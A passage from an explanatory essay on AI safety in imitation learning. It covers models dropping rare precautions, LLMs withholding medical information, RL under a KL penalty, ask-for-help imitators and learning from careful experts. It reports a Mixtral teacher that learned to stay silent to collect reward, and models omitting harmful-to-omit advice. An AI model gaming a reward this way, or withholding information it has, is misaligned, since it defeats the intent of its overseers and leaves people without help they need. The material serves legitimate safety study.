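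The model evidently had the information and withheld it. Gringras suggests that safety training penalizes harmful statements much more heavily than harmful omissions. The five models in the main comparison omitted more when the question came from a patient, by 0.38 points on a four-point scale when Opus did the scoring and by 0.22 when another model did. With the second judge, the difference for Opus itself was only 0.06.

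Evaluations can also overlook omissions. The second judge found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the answers that Opus scored as having one. Gringras blames the scoring rules, because two physicians applying the same rules agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

Combining several models may not solve the problem of harmful omissions. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), omissions made up 60.4% of the harmful answers from groups of models and 44.5% of those from single models. The groups gave only 48 harmful answers, and their share of omissions may be higher only because they made fewer errors of commission. Still, discussion among models seems better at removing bad advice than at supplying missing advice.

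Failing to act is most dangerous when the situation gets worse by itself, nobody else will step in, and the damage is permanent. A model that has lost a rare action is usually just useless if it controls a Minecraft character that stands still or a robot arm that never starts. The same loss can be disastrous if the model is a supervisor that never stops a failing process.

An AI system may also have to act long before a catastrophe to prevent it. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight in Atari games, calls a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand can prevent it. In Pong, the researchers treated moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, which the player can avoid by moving up at the last moment. But a player about to lose a point often can't prevent it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier.

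An automatic brake can make up for a lost precaution if the danger can still be avoided when the brake engages. It can't replace a precaution that was needed much earlier, such as testing a backup generator before a storm. Early precautions may also be harder to preserve, because nothing in the recording marks them as important at the time.

### How defenders of imitation might reply

A strong predictor may not collapse. The log loss penalizes the model by 4.5 nats each time it misses the precaution when it is necessary, so a capable network with enough varied examples should learn it.

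This reply doesn't help when the input lacks the relevant cue, because even a perfect predictor would then have about a 63% chance of omitting the precaution at least once in 1,000 steps. More capable networks may find indirect signs of the cue that smaller ones miss, but only if the data contains them.

Collapse can make an imitator safer than the people it learned from, because it removes rare mistakes and rare malice. Suppose people commit sabotage once in a million working days. A million copies of a perfect imitator would commit about one act of sabotage a day, while copies that always took the most common action would commit none. The same effect removed scattered blunders from chess play learned by imitation. But collapse can also remove careful actions when they are rare, because it depends only on how common an action is.

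Omitting precautions is also less dangerous than hostile planning. A system that has lost a precaution can only do harm through what it controls, and it doesn't hide the loss or resist correction, so people can retrain it after an accident if they survive it.

But that limit is high if the imitator's job is to guard against something worse. Cohen began *Just Imitate Humans?* by asking whether large numbers of fast human imitations could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. An imitator that almost always lets things continue could fail to stop such a project. Judging by their advice on moral dilemmas, language models already lean toward inaction. They preferred it more strongly than people did in a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in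 AI's moral advice*.

### What reinforcement learning does to the argument

Developers train most deployed language models further with reinforcement learning, so these models aren't pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to such systems. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a much greater risk.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the trained model close to the imitator it started from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may not keep the model close to the people being imitated. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. A model that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

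Unfamiliar situations make this worse. A careful predictor has to treat many human actions as possible there, especially simple ones, and reinforcement learning can find whichever earns the most reward. For an idealized predictor, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove that more training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly, because new simple situations keep occurring.

They tested part of the theory with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model played a teacher and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the trained teacher could depart from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

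With the larger allowance, the teacher learned to stay silent, and the student did too. Nearly all of the divergence came at the start of the conversation. After a few silent turns, the original model also predicted silence, so continued silence added almost no divergence. Reinforcement learning exploited something resembling the copying shortcut. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat version in 84.7%.

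Cohen, Hutter and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The same allowance could also let a trained model drop a precaution that the original model had learned properly. If the original model takes a precaution 99% of the time, a trained model that never takes it uses about 4.6 nats of the allowance each time the precaution is necessary.

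### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that asks a person for help. It keeps a list of possible models of the person and updates how plausible each one is whenever the person acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It selects the most plausible models. A setting called α controls how many, with a smaller α including more.
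2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it lets the person choose.

Suppose two models are still plausible when the precaution from the earlier example becomes necessary. One has learned to take the precaution, and the other has collapsed onto the most frequent human action.

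| | Take the precaution | Omit it | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that learned it | 99% | 1% | |
| Collapsed model | 1% | 99% | |
| Imitator | 1% | 1% | 98% |

The person omits the precaution in 1% of the cases where the imitator asks, so the total chance of an omission is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2%. An ordinary clone that had settled on the collapsed model would omit it 99% of the time.

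The method covers omissions because carrying on is also an action, and the imitator doesn't overestimate how often the person would carry on. If the correct model is among those the imitator selects, the probability that it takes a given action itself is at most the person's probability, p. It also asks the person to act with probability θ, which adds θp. The total is therefore at most (1 + θ)p, or no more than 2p.

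The imitator also learns from the answers. If the two models start out equally plausible and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator drops the collapsed model once it has seen the person take the precaution eight times. If such a moment comes once every 1,000 steps, that takes roughly 8,000 steps, and the person has to be available throughout.

Having an imitator ask a person when it is unsure does less to preserve precautions that people take only occasionally. Suppose a person stops in 4% of similar-looking situations, and the imitator can't yet rule out a model that never stops. The imitator continues 96% of the time and asks the person what to do the other 4%. The person stops in 4% of those cases, so the overall rate of stopping falls to 0.16% until the imitator learns more.

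Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client quits once it becomes clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

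They also prove that the imitator queries the person less often over time, and that an event remains unlikely if it would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge. If the person would never cause an event, the imitator won't either, as long as the correct model remains among those it selects. But if the person might cause the event, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is uninformative unless their chance of causing it is below about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, even with the most favorable values in the formula. People's lapses are far more common than that, so the factor of two at each step is more useful for omissions.

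All of this assumes that one of the imitator's models is exactly right, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The assumption fails if nothing in the input shows when the precaution is necessary. All the plausible models may then predict that the person will carry on, so the imitator doesn't ask. Developers also have to choose α without knowing how plausible the correct model was at the start.

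The method isn't yet practical for large networks either, and its exact form is intractable, according to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues. Training several networks and checking where their outputs differ might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks could all make the same mistake. Where the method does work, the cautious imitator could also be the starting point for reinforcement learning, under a principle they summarize as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a model that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person.

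Asking a person for help takes time and only works if the person answers well. A driver can't respond to a question in the instant before a collision. Users who face many requests may approve them without checking, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent did with most of the dangerous commands.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine how much an agent needs to ask for help. Most theories of learning count an agent as successful if its average error falls toward zero. This standard is too weak when harm is permanent, because a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per step becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. They therefore require the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a human mentor.

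In general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help provably must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable by ordinary standards, and situations that look similar call for similar actions, the agent can ask less and less often while coming to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to settings where an action can permanently change what happens later.

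The assumption about similar situations matters most for rare precautions. If a safe scene and a dangerous one differ only by a faint warning sign, the agent has to represent them as very different. A network that has learned to ignore the sign represents them as nearly the same, so nothing triggers a request for help.

### Learning from how careful people are

People often slow down or take more care when a mistake could be catastrophic. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use this extra care as evidence of how serious a danger is. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards and penalties that would explain a person's behavior.

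One experiment used a small grid with a goal at one end and a cliff along one side. The player chose a level of care c for each move. The move went in the intended direction with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ and in a wrong direction otherwise. Each additional level of care reduced the player's score by the same number of points.

Each extra level halves the chance of a slip, so the player's choice shows roughly how bad a slip would be. If each level uses k points, going from level 9 to level 10 is worthwhile only if the expected harm from a slip is at least 1,024k points. Stopping at level 10 implies that the harm is less than 2,048k. A player who chooses level 3 is guarding against a slip less than one-sixtieth as harmful.

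A standard method that wasn't given the levels of care learned from 10,000 computer-generated runs that the cliff was bad, but greatly underestimated how bad. With levels of care, 100 computer-generated runs were enough to show how bad it was. Ten runs by one of the researchers were also enough, although the estimates varied considerably from place to place.

This kind of information could provide the penalties that ordinary demonstrations lack. It is also a reason not to filter a careful person's pauses out of the recordings.

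So far the evidence comes from a tiny game in which the player signaled the level of care directly, by holding down a key. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using a person's speed as a substitute in more realistic settings, but people also slow down because they are tired, distracted or unfamiliar with the controls. A system that plans around inferred penalties is also no longer just imitating people, so Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation no longer applies to it. If it infers the wrong penalties, it may do things no person would do.
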